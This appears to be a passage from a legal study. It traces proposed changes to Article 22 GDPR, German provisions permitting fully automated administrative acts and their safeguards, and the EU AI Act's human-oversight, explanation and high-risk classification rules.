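On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus (2025/0360), a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws. The Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026) reproduces the Commission's wording. Under this wording, a decision with legal or similarly significant effects "may be based solely on automated processing" only where one of the three exceptions applies. The exceptions for decisions authorised by law or based on explicit consent would stay the same. The contract exception would apply even if the decision could also be made without full automation.

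The Commission justified both changes on grounds of legal certainty. The new opening would make clear that automated decisions are lawful under certain conditions. This has been the law since the SCHUFA judgment, and "may … only where" arguably expresses a prohibition with exceptions better than the present text does. But the new wording would no longer say that the individual has a right. People could still complain about an unlawful decision, because the GDPR gives them remedies against any infringement. The change might still influence how courts interpret the article in doubtful cases, because the article would be framed around what controllers may do rather than what people can refuse.

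The change to the contract exception goes further. In its 2018 guidelines, the Article 29 Working Party said that an automated decision is not necessary if the controller could use an effective but less intrusive method. A human decision could be such a method. Under the Commission's recital, a controller could automate a decision even if a human could make it. The controller would have to choose the least intrusive of several equally effective automated solutions, but would no longer have to compare them with a human decision.

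There is a reasonable case for reading "necessary" less strictly. A human can make almost any decision in principle, so on a strict reading hardly any automated decision would be necessary for a contract, and the exception would be almost useless. An online lender that promises an answer within seconds cannot have an employee read every application, and the applicant would still have the right to human intervention afterwards. The counterargument is that the controller decides what to promise in its contracts. If speed is enough to make automation necessary, a company can create the necessity by advertising a fast answer.

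The proposal also contained a drafting error. It replaced paragraphs 1 and 2 with a single new paragraph 1 but left paragraph 3, which sets out the minimum safeguards, unchanged. Paragraph 3 would therefore have referred to "points (a) and (c) of paragraph 2", which would no longer have existed. A court would probably have read this as a reference to the new paragraph 1. Still, the error was unfortunate in an amendment intended to create legal certainty, and it affected the only paragraph that expressly grants a right to human intervention.

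The proposal would have changed little for public authorities, because it left the exception for decisions authorised by law as it was. The Commission could have written the Court's interpretation into the text, but it did not add human intervention to that exception.

### Objections and the Council's drafts

Privacy organisations opposed the package as a whole. According to Agence Europe's *‘omnibus’ simplification package marks start of long battle over EU’s digital framework*, the campaign group noyb called it "the biggest attack on privacy rights in years" on the day it appeared. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, and the European Data Protection Supervisor, who monitors the EU institutions, issued a joint opinion on the proposal in February 2026.

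Meanwhile, the member state governments negotiated in the Council, whose presidency circulated a compromise text on 20 February 2026. *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by EDRi, a network of digital rights organisations, reports that this text deleted the amendment to Article 22 and its recital. EDRi welcomed the deletion. It objected that the Commission's version might make it easier to justify automated decisions in contracts, and recommended that the governments reject any reopening of the article. In *The Digital Omnibus*, EDRi took the deletion as a sign that policymakers were listening to civil society, academics and regulators.

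The presidency's draft negotiating mandate of 22 June 2026, in the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), again contained a new Article 22. It restored the wording of a right but kept the Commission's wider contract exception. It also restated the article in full, which fixed the broken reference to the safeguards.

| | GDPR in force | Commission, November 2025 | Council presidency draft, June 2026 |
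|---|---|---|---|
| Form of the rule | A right not to be subject to the decision | The decision is lawful only if an exception applies | A right not to be subject to the decision, unless an exception applies |
| Contract | The decision must be necessary | Necessary, even if a human could decide | Necessary, even if a human could decide |
| Authorising law | Must contain suitable measures | Unchanged | Unchanged |
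| Explicit consent | Permits the decision | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Express right to human intervention | For contract and consent | For contract and consent, with a broken reference | For contract and consent |

The June draft was a compromise. It would restore the word "right" for those who feared that the Commission's opening words would weaken the article, and give companies the more generous test of necessity. But restoring the word could revive the old dispute over whether the article is a prohibition or a right that people must invoke themselves, because the governments would be choosing the word again after the Court had interpreted it as a prohibition. The draft's recital describes a right with exceptions and does not mention a prohibition. But nothing in the draft suggests that the presidency wanted to overturn the judgment, and a court would need clearer evidence before concluding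 that people must now invoke the right themselves.

Some supporters of reform were also dissatisfied with the Council's drafts. In *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee*, Barczentewicz (2026) complained that they trimmed the binding text, expanded the recitals and left more to the regulators whose strict interpretations had made reform necessary. On Article 22, this criticism fits the February draft, which would have left the meaning of "necessary" to regulators and courts, but not the June draft, which settles the meaning in the article itself.

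After the June draft, the governments' ambassadors examined a further compromise on 7 October but did not adopt it. They agreed on a mandate two weeks later. Rijo (2026), in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*, reports that the late changes included stronger protection for trade secrets and a Commission report on the burden on small companies. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the mandate. Rudl links Germany's dissatisfaction to the rules on cookies and the lack of an impact assessment, not to automated decisions.

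The European Parliament had not adopted a position by late October. Its members had tabled more than 1,000 amendments to the package, and Rudl expected a common position in February 2027. Negotiations between the two institutions can begin only after that. In March 2026, the heads of state and government had called for agreement on all such packages by the end of the year, a deadline this timetable would miss.

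In December 2026 Article 22 therefore still applies in its 2016 wording, as interpreted by the Court. An authority planning an automated decision cannot rely on the proposed changes. Even if the contract exception became wider, the authority would still need a law authorising its automated administrative acts. Neither the Commission's proposal nor the June draft would add human intervention to the requirements for that law.

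## Germany permits administrative acts without an official, from 2017

Since 1 January 2017, German law has expressly allowed authorities to issue administrative acts without an official dealing with the individual case. The reform started in tax law. According to *Steuer 4.0* (Kube 2021), an official often has less than 20 minutes to check an employee's tax return, and tax suits computers because so much of it consists of figures. The federal government proposed fully automated tax assessments in December 2015. In May 2016 the Bundestag's Finance Committee recommended similar provisions for social benefits and general administration, to keep the three procedural codes consistent and to make procedures faster and cheaper.

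The reform also ended an old dispute over whether a machine can issue an administrative act. In 1959 the lawyer Karl Zeidler argued that it could not, because an administrative act is a "sovereign measure" and taking one requires a human act of will. Hans Peter Bull replied in 1964 that officials exercise this will when they decide to hand a procedure over to a machine. Ludwigs and Velling find this reply convincing, and under the 2017 provisions a machine's notices are administrative acts like any other. Bull's argument does not extend to discretionary decisions, however, because officials can decide in advance to apply a fixed rule to every applicant but cannot weigh the circumstances of an applicant whose case they have never seen. This helps to explain why the legislature excluded discretion from automated acts.

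### The conditions in § 35a

In Lexmea's copy of the VwVfG, § 35a lets an authority issue an administrative act without an official only if a legal provision permits the automation and the authority has neither discretion nor a margin of assessment.

The permission can come from a statute, a government regulation or a municipal by-law. A city council can therefore permit automation in a by-law within its own powers, but the head of a permit office cannot do so in an internal guideline. If the decisions are essential to people's fundamental rights, parliament has to give the permission itself.

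One practical reason for leaving this choice to lawmakers is that somebody has to reprogram the system after every change in the law, which can take a long time if the program is complex. A lawmaker who permits automation accepts that delay. Ludwigs and Velling also mention that automation increases the risk that the state will be liable for a programming error.

A later law on a particular subject can permit automated decisions even where the authority has discretion, within the limits of the constitution, because more specific statutes take precedence over the VwVfG. German lawyers therefore describe the VwVfG's exclusion of discretion as a warning to the legislature. Bavaria left the exclusion out of its 2022 digital act. A proposal published by the Austrian parliament would permit fully automated written decisions under Austria's general procedural law.

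Commentators also disagree about where discretion ends. Suppose a city may waive a fee, and a binding guideline requires it to do so for everyone who holds a disability card. The city then has no discretion left for cardholders, and a program can apply the guideline as easily as a statute. Another applicant may have no card but a family situation so unusual that only a waiver would be lawful. The city has no discretion left here either, but a program would have to recognise what makes the situation unusual. Ludwigs and Velling would allow full automation for the cardholders but not for the second applicant. Some commentators would allow it in neither case, because the statute still grants discretion.

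Commentators also disagree about bound decisions that depend on a vague legal term. Several want to exclude these from automation because they consider such terms hard to apply, whether or not a court can fully review the result. Ludwigs and Velling object that neither the wording of § 35a nor its drafting history supports this exclusion. They expect the dispute to matter little in practice, because the duty to consider individual statements will usually bring an official into complicated cases anyway.

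§ 35a does not apply uniformly across Germany. By 2023, seven states had copied it into their own procedural acts, and six others applied it because their acts refer to the federal text. The Landtag von Baden-Württemberg (2021) adopted its copy on 4 February 2021, four years after the federal provision took effect. Bremen and Thuringia had no equivalent in 2023. Ludwigs and Velling considered fully automated acts unlawful there until a law permitted them, partly because Article 22 GDPR requires a legal basis.

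### The three codes compared

The parallel provisions for social benefits (§ 31a SGB X) and tax (§ 155(4) AO) instead allow automation directly, unless there is a reason for an official to handle the individual case.

| | § 35a VwVfG | § 31a SGB X | § 155(4) AO |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it covers | Administrative acts in general | Administrative acts on social benefits | Tax assessments, credits for tax already deducted and advance payments |
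| Is separate permission needed? | Yes, from a statute, regulation or by-law | No | No |
| Is discretion excluded? | Yes, expressly, as is a margin of assessment | Not expressly, but discretion is a reason to involve an official | Not expressly; the general test is whether there is a reason to involve an official |
| What brings an official in? | Relevant facts that the automatic procedure would not pick up | Any reason for individual handling, including such facts | The risk filter, selection by chance or by an official, or an entry by the taxpayer |

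Under § 35a, a lawmaker has to choose each procedure that an authority may automate, whereas tax and benefits offices make this choice themselves. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer report the view that the broader rule for these offices is more adaptable, because they can automate more as technology improves. The disadvantage is that an office that benefits from the savings also judges whether its own program is good enough.

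This is a particular concern with social benefits, because § 31a SGB X covers almost everything in the field, whereas § 155(4) AO covers one type of procedure. A typical use of § 31a is to adjust the amount of current benefits in many identical cases, but its wording also covers a first decision on someone's claim. In its explanation, the Finance Committee limited this by requiring an official whenever a machine cannot apply the legal conditions to the facts, as well as for discretion and margins of assessment.

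### An automated tax assessment

Suppose a nurse files her tax return through ELSTER, the tax administration's online system. Her employer has already reported her wages and the tax it deducted. She adds the cost of travelling to work and €2,400 for a course in intensive care.

The software first checks her return with a risk filter. § 88(5) AO allows tax offices to use an automated risk management system to decide which cases need further investigation. According to Schmidt, the administration built such a system into the common software it has developed under the KONSENS agreement, in force since 2007. The system selects returns according to how much they need checking. An unusually expensive course might be enough to flag the nurse's return, but she cannot find out because the criteria are confidential. If taxpayers knew that claims below a certain amount passed unchecked, some would claim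 just under it.

The statute partly compensates for this secrecy. Officials must examine the returns that the filter flags and a sufficient random sample. They can also select returns themselves, and the administration must review the system regularly. The random sample is important because it can reveal errors in returns that the filter did not flag.

A filter can also be one-sided if it checks only for exaggerated claims. In a 2016 statement to the Bundestag, Brandt argued that a tax office must investigate so that the state receives what it is due, "not less, but also not more". If the nurse forgets to claim an expense, she pays too much, but a one-sided filter will let her return through and no official will notice the omission.

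She can also ask for an official herself. The return has a free-text field for information that, in the taxpayer's opinion, calls for individual handling. If she writes there that her employer required the course but refused to pay for it, and that she is unsure how to classify the cost, this is a reason under § 155(4) AO for an official to deal with her case. Her opinion is enough, so the software does not have to classify her case as unusual. The other two codes have no comparable rule on how to ask for an official.

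The field on the tax return comes close to a right to human intervention, but the taxpayer has to use it before she knows the result. Someone whose return looks simple has no reason to ask for an official to review it until an unexpected notice arrives.

If the software diverts the tax return, an official examines it and may send it back to the automated procedure. Under German law, the assessment still counts as fully automated unless the official makes a change too significant for the case to go back. Under Article 22 GDPR, however, the decision is arguably no longer based "solely" on automated processing if the official really checked the deduction and approved it unchanged.

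The software then calculates the tax and issues the notice. If the nurse disagrees, she can file an *Einspruch*, the tax code's version of the objection, within one month. The tax office that issued the notice decides on the objection and has to re-examine the whole case. It may increase the tax, but must warn her first so that she can withdraw the objection. The procedure is free, but filing an objection does not normally postpone payment.

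### Individual statements, hearings and reasons

Outside tax law, the main safeguard before an automated decision is § 24(1) sentence 3 VwVfG, which the legislature added together with § 35a. An authority that uses automatic devices to issue administrative acts must consider factual statements by the person concerned that matter to the individual case and that the automatic procedure would miss (text from Gesetze im Internet, the federal government's online collection of statutes).

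If the woman in the parking permit example mentions her recent move in the application and attaches the tenancy agreement, the city has to take this into account. The program reads only the register, so the city must divert the case to an official. An online form that accepts only an address and a number plate would make this duty hard to fulfil. If the city wrongly fails to divert a case and the delay causes financial loss, it may have to pay compensation.

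However, the duty covers only facts and does not give anyone a general right to an official. An applicant who writes only that she does not trust the program has stated no fact relevant to her permit. The provision also guarantees less human involvement as software improves. A program that could read the tenancy agreement itself would "pick up" the new address, and § 24(1) sentence 3 would then no longer require any human involvement.

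It also helps only people who know what they need to tell the authority. For example, a man might receive an automated broadcasting fee notice even though his flatmate already pays the fee for their flat. He made no application and had no form on which to mention the flatmate. A hearing would have given him the chance, but the 1976 exception for acts issued with automatic devices, § 28(2) no. 4 VwVfG, allows the broadcaster to skip the hearing.

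Scholars disagree about whether this exception covers fully automated acts. Ludwigs and Velling think it does, because a fully automated procedure also uses automatic devices, only more extensively. They acknowledge that the exception's original justification, the limited storage capacity of early computers, no longer holds. In defence of the exception, they cite the view that § 24(1) sentence 3 now protects individual fairness. The broadcasting fee example suggests that this protection is incomplete, since a hearing prompts people to provide information that they did not know was relevant. Authorities may still hold a hearing under the exception, and an automatic message asking for comments before the notice goes out would take little effort.

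The relaxed duty to give reasons causes fewer problems. An authority can omit reasons anyway when it grants an application or when the person can easily see why it made the decision. Ludwigs and Velling think these general exceptions already cover most automated acts, so the special exception for automated acts adds nothing. If a program refuses an application for a reason the applicant cannot see, the authority should explain the refusal.

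An automated notice also needs no signature or official's name. Ludwigs and Velling would require a statement that a machine issued it. Many German notices have long included a line stating that the authority produced them by data processing and that they are valid without a signature. This line does not show recipients whether an official considered their case, because it also appears when an official decided the case and a computer only printed the notice.

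### Which law authorises the decision?

Since 1 June 2020, § 10a of the states' treaty on the broadcasting fee (*Vollständig automatisierter Erlass von Bescheiden*) has allowed the regional broadcasters to issue their fee decisions fully automatically. The provision contains only this permission and the exclusion, repeated from § 35a, of decisions that involve discretion or a margin of assessment.

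For vehicle registration, the Road Traffic Act permits automation in principle, and a government regulation sets out the details. The government introduced online registration in stages from 2015 until it covered all standard transactions for private individuals. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer also list provisions in the laws on electrical equipment, batteries and federal employees' travel expenses.

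These permissions also matter for the GDPR, because Article 22(2)(b) requires an authorising law. § 35a allows automation only where another legal provision permits it, so a city cannot rely on § 35a alone. The authorising law is therefore the broadcasting treaty or the Road Traffic Act. In tax and social law, § 155(4) AO and § 31a SGB X authorise automation themselves.

It is harder to say whether these laws contain suitable measures. § 10a of the broadcasting treaty mentions none, so it would not satisfy Article 22(2)(b) on its own. But "law" can also mean the national rules as a whole, and Article 22 does not clearly require the permission and the safeguards to be in the same statute. Ludwigs and Velling similarly write that compliance with the GDPR depends on the permitting provisions and supplementary rules as well as on § 35a. On this reading, the exclusion of discretion, the duty to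 consider individual statements and the objection procedure all count as safeguards for the broadcasting fee.

This reading is more practical because it spares lawmakers from copying general procedural rules into every statute. But none of the 2017 provisions expressly gives people a right to have a human re-examine an automated decision, and the Court of Justice has treated that right as a minimum since its SCHUFA judgment. The tax code's free-text field applies before the decision is made, and § 24(1) sentence 3 does not mention a human. Whether German law meets the Court's standard therefore depends mainly on the objection procedure.

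Even if the objection procedure is sufficient, there are two further problems. § 35a does not require the sector law to mention it or to use particular wording, whereas recital 71 GDPR refers to decisions that a law "expressly" authorises. A permission that is only implied might therefore satisfy § 35a but not Article 22. And § 31a SGB X does not distinguish between a routine pension increase and a disability assessment, although Article 22(4) GDPR sets stricter conditions for automated decisions that use health data.

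Some older automated systems, such as traffic lights and computer-marked multiple-choice exams, have no express legal permission. Ludwigs and Velling would let them continue without it, arguing that they do not pose the dangers that § 35a addresses. This argument holds for an ordinary traffic light, which processes no personal data, so the GDPR does not apply. But an exam candidate's answers are personal data. If the computer's mark is itself the decision that the candidate has failed, Article 22 still requires an authorising law, even if § 35a is read more narrowly. Some scholars would examine whether the marking only prepares a decision that the examiners then take.

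### Decisions without permission

An automated act that lacks the required permission is normally unlawful but still valid. It binds the recipient until the authority or a court sets it aside. One reason is that the line between partial and full automation is hard to draw, so the mistake is rarely obvious enough to make the act void.

Recipients of broadcasting fee notices challenged them in court. On 10 December 2021 the Higher Administrative Court of North Rhine-Westphalia had no serious doubts that a broadcaster had cured any breach of the state's version of § 35a, at the latest when it decided on the recipient's objection. This assumes that the broadcaster did not also automate that decision without permission, since the decision would then have had the same defect as the notice.

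Ludwigs and Velling support the result. They regard § 35a as a procedural rule and would apply § 45 VwVfG, the provision on curing procedural errors, by analogy. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer disagree because § 45 lists the errors an authority can cure, and a breach of § 35a is not among them. In their view, an official who takes over the case would have to start a new procedure and issue a new act.

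The dispute often makes little difference to the recipient. Under § 46 VwVfG, a person cannot have an act annulled merely because of a procedural error that obviously did not affect the result. In a bound decision the law fixes the result, so a correctly calculated fee notice will usually stand even if no law permitted the program to issue it. But if the program decided a case that called for discretion, nobody exercised that discretion, and the act has a substantive defect that a later procedural step cannot cure.

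German procedural law therefore gives authorities only a weak incentive to obtain permission first, though data protection law gives them a stronger one. Curing the error keeps the notice in force but does not create the authorising law that Article 22 required when the program made the decision. A data protection authority could still order the broadcaster to stop.

### The objection procedure as human intervention

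When an official reviews an objection, the person gets much of what Article 22(3) GDPR describes. The official must also give reasons for rejecting the objection, whereas Article 22(3) does not expressly require reasons for the outcome of a human intervention.

Article 22(3) refers to intervention "on the part of the controller", whereas under the general rules a higher authority may make the final decision on an objection. The objection procedure should still meet this requirement, because the authority that issued the act has to reconsider it first, and if an official does so, the intervention comes from the controller. The higher authority adds a more independent review, except where the issuing body decides on objections itself, as tax offices and broadcasters do.

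The one-month deadline is more of a limitation, because Article 22 sets no time limit for demanding human intervention. However, EU law generally accepts reasonable deadlines for legal remedies, and every automated notice that can be challenged must explain how, where and by when to contest it. If this information is missing or wrong, the recipient generally has a year to contest the notice. These rules make the deadline easier to defend, but once it has passed, the recipient depends largely on the authority's willingness to reopen the case.

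Charging for an objection could conflict with the GDPR. Tax and social benefits offices charge no fee. In general administration, an unsuccessful objector may have to pay a fee and some of the authority's expenses, depending on the applicable law. Article 12(5) GDPR requires controllers to act free of charge on requests under Articles 15 to 22, unless a request is manifestly unfounded or excessive. If an objection is the only way to obtain human intervention, there is a strong argument that the authority may not charge for that part of the review.

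The suspensive effect of an objection also offers only limited protection. It helps someone whom the authority has ordered to do something, but not the woman whose parking permit the city refused, because suspending a refusal does not grant a permit. It normally does not help the man with the mistaken broadcasting fee notice either, because public charges are exempt from it. Article 22 does not require suspension, but a human review that comes too late may be of little use to either of them.

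A bigger gap exists where there is no objection procedure. Bavaria, Lower Saxony and North Rhine-Westphalia abolished it for large parts of their administration in the 2000s. All three kept it for certain fields, and in some of these Bavaria lets people choose between filing an objection and going straight to court. If a state permits automation in a field without an objection procedure, the only human review comes from a court, which is not part of the controller. Court fees may also deter people from disputing small sums. The state would need to provide another form of human review to meet the standard in the SCHUFA judgment.

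Even where the objection procedure exists, an authority might try to automate it. A decision on an objection is itself an administrative act, so § 35a applies to it. Mario Martini and David Nink, whom Ludwigs and Velling cite, argue that a machine may not review whether an act was expedient, because the purpose of § 35a excludes such assessments. This argument is strong for discretionary acts but weakest for bound decisions, which are the acts § 35a allows machines to issue. In a bound decision the authority has only one lawful option, so there is no expediency to review.

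The permission for the broadcasting fee does not clearly rule out automated decisions on objections either. It covers fee "decisions" (*Bescheide*), and the German term for a decision on an objection is *Widerspruchsbescheid*. A broadcaster could argue that the permission extends to objections that only dispute whether the law was applied correctly. The better view is that it does not, because a person who objects usually presents facts that the first procedure missed, and § 24(1) sentence 3 requires individual consideration in that situation. If the objection procedure is also supposed to provide the human intervention that Article 22(2)(b) requires, a second automated decision would defeat that purpose.

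The wording of tax law distinguishes more clearly between granting and rejecting an objection. § 155(4) AO allows the office to amend or cancel an assessment automatically, so software could correct the nurse's notice after she objects. The provision does not mention decisions that reject an objection. However, the tax code lets the highest tax authorities reject groups of pending objections by general order once a top court has settled the legal question. People issue that order without examining each taxpayer's case.

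The objection procedure can therefore provide human intervention only where the state has kept the procedure and an official carries out the review. Ludwigs and Velling refer to proposals to strengthen the procedure for fully automated acts.

### Amendments in 2026

The legislature had an opportunity to do so when it revised the VwVfG in 2026. The *Gesetz für den Bürokratierückbau im Bereich des Bundesministeriums des Innern* (Bundesgesetzblatt, 2026), an act of 3 July on reducing bureaucracy, makes electronic communication between authorities and the public the norm. It did not change § 35a, the duty to consider individual statements, or the exceptions for hearings and reasons. More applications are now likely to arrive in a form that software can process directly, but the rules on when an official must be involved are still those of 2017.

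The act goes further for the allowance that federal civil servants receive towards their medical costs. Where hospitals or other providers can exchange billing data electronically with the responsible office, the office now grants the allowance without an application and does not have to hear the civil servant first. The act does not expressly permit full automation here, but it removes two occasions on which the civil servant would have told the office about the case.

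The objection procedure belongs to a different statute, the Code of Administrative Court Procedure. The Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Siebten Gesetzes zur Änderung der Verwaltungsgerichtsordnung und anderer Gesetze* (2026), a government bill of 2 September, would amend that code, whose last comprehensive reforms were in 1996 and 2001. The government justifies the bill on the grounds that the conditions under which the administrative courts work have changed extensively.

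## From the Commission's 2021 draft to the AI Act: human oversight as a duty

Article 22 GDPR and § 35a VwVfG regulate decisions, but the draft AI Regulation that the European Commission proposed on 21 April 2021, COM(2021) 206, dealt with the systems behind them. It treated AI systems much as EU law treats machines or medical devices, where the manufacturer has to make the product safe before selling it and the buyer has to follow the instructions. Human oversight was one of the safety features the draft required.

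The draft's strictest duties concerned high-risk AI systems. Most of these duties fell on the provider, the organisation that develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The draft called the organisation that uses the system the "user", and the final Act calls it the "deployer". A city that builds a system for its own benefits office is both provider and deployer.

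### Article 14 of the draft

Article 14 required providers to design high-risk systems so that people could effectively oversee them while they were in use. Oversight was meant to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, especially those that remained after the provider had met the draft's other requirements, such as those on data quality and accuracy. The provider could build oversight measures into the system or specify measures for the user to carry out. For a system that assesses benefit claims, the provider could build in a display showing the caseworker which facts led to a refusal, or instruct the user to have a second caseworker check a sample of refusals.

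The measures had to enable the overseers to understand the system's capacities and limitations fully, notice when it malfunctioned or performed unexpectedly, and interpret its output correctly. In any particular situation, overseers had to be free to disregard, override or reverse the output, or not to use the system. They also had to be able to interrupt it with a "stop" button or a similar procedure.

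If an automated system refused a claim because it had missed the claimant's second child, a caseworker who noticed the error could correct the refusal, but the claimant could not use Article 14 to demand that a person check the decision.

Overseers also had to remain aware of automation bias, particularly when a system gave information or recommendations for a human decision. The Commission had warned in 1992 that officials may trust computers too much, and Article 14 of its draft now named the problem. But a provider can only encourage awareness, for instance by displaying warnings or hiding the system's recommendation until the caseworker has recorded her own view. Article 14 did not require the provider to show that such measures helped overseers catch errors.

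The draft set a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, the recognition of people at a distance, for example by comparing faces on a station's cameras with a police database. The user could not act on a match unless at least two people had verified and confirmed it. The draft did not require them to work separately, so the second person could simply have agreed with the first.

### What users had to do

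The Council of the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Articles 1-29, Annexes I-IV)* (2021), a working paper with Italy's comments, sets the governments' suggestions beside the Commission's text. Article 29 of that text required users to follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and keep the logs it generated. Users who controlled the input data had to make sure it was relevant. If they had reason to think the system presented a risk, they had to stop using it and inform the provider.

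The draft left users free to organise their own staff for oversight. According to its preamble, overseers should have the necessary competence, training and authority, but no article obliged users to choose such people. Suppose a benefits office gives its caseworkers a system with a clearly marked override button, but their manager demands a written justification for every override and measures how many cases each caseworker closes per hour. The caseworkers will rarely press the button, even though the provider has met its design duty.

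The draft gave affected people no right to human intervention, to an explanation or to complain to the supervisory authority. A benefits office did not have to tell claimants that it used a high-risk system, because the duties to inform people covered only a few cases, such as chatbots, emotion recognition and deepfakes. The Commission expected that traceable systems, and strong checks on them once they were in use, would enable people to obtain redress under existing law.

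It was defensible to leave human intervention to Article 22 GDPR, since a second right with different conditions could have caused confusion. But Article 22 does not apply when an official really makes the decision with a system's help, and this is where the Commission saw a particular danger of automation bias. Someone whose caseworker had relied too heavily on a recommendation would therefore have had no AI-specific claim under either the GDPR or the draft.

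### Who argued for more rights, and what the final Act contains

In a joint opinion in June 2021, the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor criticised the draft for overlooking the individuals affected by AI systems, and urged the legislators to address their rights and remedies. The European Parliament took up the criticism in its position of 14 June 2023, which added a fundamental rights impact assessment, a right to complain and a right to an explanation. Consumer organisations also campaigned for the right to an explanation. The European consumer federation BEUC counts Article 86 as a success of its campaign in *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision-making* (2026), but does not show how much it influenced the negotiators.

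The EU adopted the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, on 13 June 2024. The table takes the Act's current wording from the European Commission's *Article 14*, *Article 26* and *Article 86*, which reproduce the text as amended in July 2026.

| | Commission draft, April 2021 | AI Act, as amended in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding the system (Art. 14) | Overseers can "fully" understand its capacities and limitations | Overseers can "properly" understand the relevant capacities and limitations |
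| Override and stop (Art. 14) | Overseers can disregard, override or reverse an output and interrupt the system | The same, and the system must come to a halt in a safe state |
| Remote biometric identification (Art. 14) | At least two people confirm a match | At least two competent people with authority confirm it separately; EU or national law can waive the separate check for policing, migration, border control and asylum |
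| Choice of overseers (Art. 26) | The user organises its own staff | The deployer must assign people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support |
| Information to those affected (Art. 26) | No general duty | The deployer must tell people if an Annex III system makes or assists decisions about them |
| Fundamental rights impact assessment (Art. 27) | None | Public bodies must carry one out before first use |
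| Explanation (Art. 86) | No right | A right to an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision |
| Human intervention | No right | No right |

The change from "fully" to "properly" weakened the requirement for overseers but made it more realistic. Often nobody, including the developers, can fully understand a large machine-learning system, but a caseworker can still learn that a system performs badly on claims from self-employed people.

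Article 26(2) matters more in everyday practice because it applies to offices that discourage caseworkers from departing from the system's output. An overseer who gets into trouble with her manager for doing so arguably lacks the "authority" and "support" that the deployer must provide. The article still leaves deployers free to organise their resources, and it sets no maximum number of cases per overseer.

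Article 26 also requires deployers to keep the system's logs for at least six months, unless another law provides otherwise. The 2021 draft set no minimum. In Germany, six months covers the usual one-month period for an objection, but not the year that people generally have if their notice did not explain how to object. An authority that wants to be able to review a decision after such a late objection should keep the logs longer.

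### The impact assessment and the explanation

Article 27 requires public bodies and certain private deployers, such as those providing public services, to assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights before they first use it (Eduverse, *Obligations of providers and deployers*). The assessment must describe how and how often the deployer will use the system, whom it is likely to affect and what harm it could do to them. It must also explain how the deployer will implement human oversight and respond if the risks materialise, including its arrangements for complaints.

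Article 27 therefore requires a benefits office to plan for complaints before the first claimant makes one, but it does not require those arrangements to include a human with the power to change the result. The office must notify the supervisory authority of the outcome of its assessment, but the Act does not require that authority's approval before the office starts using the system.

Article 86 applies after a deployer has made a decision based on a high-risk system's output, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the affected person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The article does not contain the word "solely", so it can also cover a decision that an official made and signed. The deployer must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

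The right under Article 86 is subsidiary and applies only to the extent that EU law does not provide for it elsewhere. The GDPR gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic of automated decisions under Article 22. The Dutch research programme AlgoSoc has published the criticism that Article 86 is overshadowed by this older right and may have limited practical impact. The criticism is convincing for decisions that a machine makes alone. Article 86 is more useful for decisions that an official makes with the help of AI, because the GDPR's special information duty for automated decisions does not clearly extend to them.

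In Germany, Article 86 also adds to the duty to give reasons. An official who refuses a residence permit can usually give sufficient reasons without mentioning that a program rated the applicant's documents as unreliable, but an explanation under Article 86 would have to disclose the rating. The applicant could then challenge it in an objection, which remains necessary because Article 86 gives no right to a new decision.

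### Which administrative systems are high-risk

Annex III of the Act lists the areas in which AI systems count as high-risk because of their purpose. For public authorities, the most important entry covers systems used to evaluate whether people are eligible for essential public assistance benefits and services, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. The list also includes many systems for admitting and grading students, recruiting staff and prioritising emergency calls. In migration, it covers systems that help authorities examine applications for asylum, visas and residence permits. In policing, it includes systems that assess the reliability of evidence. In the courts, it covers systems that help judges research and apply the law.

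Ordinary tax assessments, vehicle registration and broadcasting fees are not on the Act's high-risk list. According to the Act's preamble, systems specifically for the administrative proceedings of tax and customs authorities do not count as law enforcement systems. The filter that checks the nurse's tax return would therefore not be high-risk merely because it looks for incorrect claims. Several procedures that German law has opened to full automation fall outside the strictest part of the AI Act, although social benefits fall within it.

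The oversight duty also applies only if a program is an "AI system". The 2021 draft defined this term broadly, including logic-based and statistical methods. Under the final Act, an AI system infers from its input how to generate its output, and the preamble excludes programs that only execute rules written entirely by people. A program that looks up the amount of a benefit in a fixed table is therefore not an AI system, even if it decides thousands of claims without an official. The boundary is less clear for expert systems, which draw conclusions from human-written knowledge. The Act's 2026 amendments include them in a list of AI technologies for the bodies that assess high-risk systems, so a system that does not learn from data can still be an AI system.

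### The exemption for preparatory tasks

Under the 2021 draft, every AI system with a purpose listed in Annex III was high-risk. During the negotiations, the member state governments wanted to exclude systems whose output was purely accessory to a decision, and Parliament wanted to cover only systems that posed a significant risk. The resulting Article 6(3) exempts a system that poses no significant risk of harm, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". The system must meet one of four conditions: it performs a narrow procedural task, improves the result of a completed human activity, detects patterns or deviations in earlier decisions without replacing or influencing the human assessment, or performs a preparatory task for an assessment.

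Suppose the migration office receives 80 pages of documents with an asylum application. A system that sorts the pages by date and makes them searchable prepares the official's work without suggesting an outcome. A system that marks three statements as contradictory also runs before the official decides, but it directs the official's attention to reasons for refusal. Calling this second system "preparatory" would apply the exemption too broadly, because its output can materially influence the decision.

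The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May, support this strict reading. According to the compliance company Enzai, they state that the conditions "must be interpreted narrowly" because Article 6(3) is an exception to rules that protect fundamental rights. The law firm Cuatrecasas adds that a provider cannot gain the exemption by dividing a system into parts if their joint outputs materially influence a decision about someone. Wilson Sonsini's *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High-Risk Under EU AI Act* (2026) gives the example of an exempt system that organises information in CVs for recruiters.

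The guidelines do not bind the courts. The consultation on the draft ran until 23 July, and EU AI Regulation Decoded's *Draft High-Risk Guidelines* (2026) reports that the Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of the year.

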